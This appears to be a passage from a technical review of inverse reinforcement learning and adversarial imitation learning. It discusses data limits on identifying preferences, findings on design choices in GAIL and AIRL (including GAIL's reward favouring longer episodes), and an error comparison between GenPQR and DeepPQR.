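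All these rates are compatible with Theorem 72 of Skalse and Abate, under which no continuous model tolerates even tiny errors in the policy. A convergence rate describes one person as the data grow, while the theorem requires a single level of accuracy that is enough for everybody. If someone prefers one action by 0.18, a few thousand choices are enough to show it clearly. A preference of 0.002 takes about 4 million choices to stand two standard errors from zero, and for any amount of data there is some preference too weak to detect.

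Limited data weakens the positive results, because they describe what an observer could learn from unlimited data, and a real observer may be far from that limit. The impossibility results hold at every sample size, but they may matter less in practice while data is scarce, because an observer with 100 demonstrations can be wrong about the person's preferred action by chance alone.

### What training adds

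Most of the guarantees above assume that the program finds the best reward for its criterion, but adversarial methods don't ensure this. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) tested how much the design choices in these methods matter. Their program had more than 50 adjustable choices, which covered most of the design of AIRL and related methods. They used it to train over 500,000 agents on ten simulated control tasks. Each task had 11 demonstrations, from either a trained agent or a human operator.

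Sorting algorithms by behavioural model doesn't show the effects of input normalisation or which learning rates work best. Normalising the inputs, so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, often had a much larger effect than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm. It improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others. With some settings, the best learning rate for the discriminator was over 100 times smaller than the best one for the policy.

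GAIL's usual reward formula, −log(1 − D), sometimes succeeded for the wrong reason. In several tasks, a run ends early if the simulated robot falls over. Because this reward is always positive, the robot earns more by staying upright, whether or not it moves like the expert. The formula did much better than the others on these tasks, but its advantage disappeared when the researchers corrected for the difference in run length. With that correction, AIRL's formula was best for demonstrations from trained agents and GAIL's was best for human ones.

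Changing the reinforcement learning algorithm can also unintentionally change the behavioural model. Two of the four algorithms in the study train policies that always take the same action in a given state. An MCE agent's policy is stochastic, so these policies can't reproduce it even in principle.

The study scored agents by their return under the task's true reward, so it measured imitation and leaves open how accurate the learned rewards were. For example, AIRL's extra shaping term made little difference to the scores, but it was meant to produce rewards that transfer. Only two of the environments had usable human data. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2021), another comparison from the same year, tuned a range of imitation methods in one set-up and recommended trying non-adversarial ones first.

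Poor training can make a positive result useless, since a guarantee about compatible rewards doesn't apply to a network that never gets near a compatible reward. An impossibility result still holds, because it covers every program regardless of how it was trained.

### Two methods with the same target

The experiments in the GenPQR paper isolate the algorithm's effect more cleanly. They compare GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method from 2020. Both methods assume the softmax model, start from the same estimated policy, and take as given that one reference action has a reward of zero, so with unlimited data they should return the same reward. Each figure below is an average over 100 repetitions in a simulated environment.

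| Demonstrated runs | Share of transitions with the reference action | DeepPQR, mean squared error | GenPQR, mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

DeepPQR learns its central quantity only from transitions where the agent takes the reference action, which happened 311 times in the smallest dataset, while GenPQR uses every transition. The gap in error between them narrows with more data, as expected for two methods with the same target, although the reference action is also more common in the largest dataset. With 40 possible actions, the reference action becomes rare again, and DeepPQR's error rises above 4 while GenPQR's stays below 0.5. The comparison comes from the GenPQR paper, but it uses an environment designed for DeepPQR.

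A further test with 20 actions added a second dataset that recorded states and noisy payoffs but no actions. This replaces the assumption about the reference action with a measured average reward in each state. With 5,000 runs of the extra data, GenPQR's error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 when it used the reference action alone. DeepPQR's error was 2.25. Here the choice of algorithm made a bigger difference than the extra data. But if the reference action's reward had been unknown, only the payoff data could have identified the true reward among the compatible ones.
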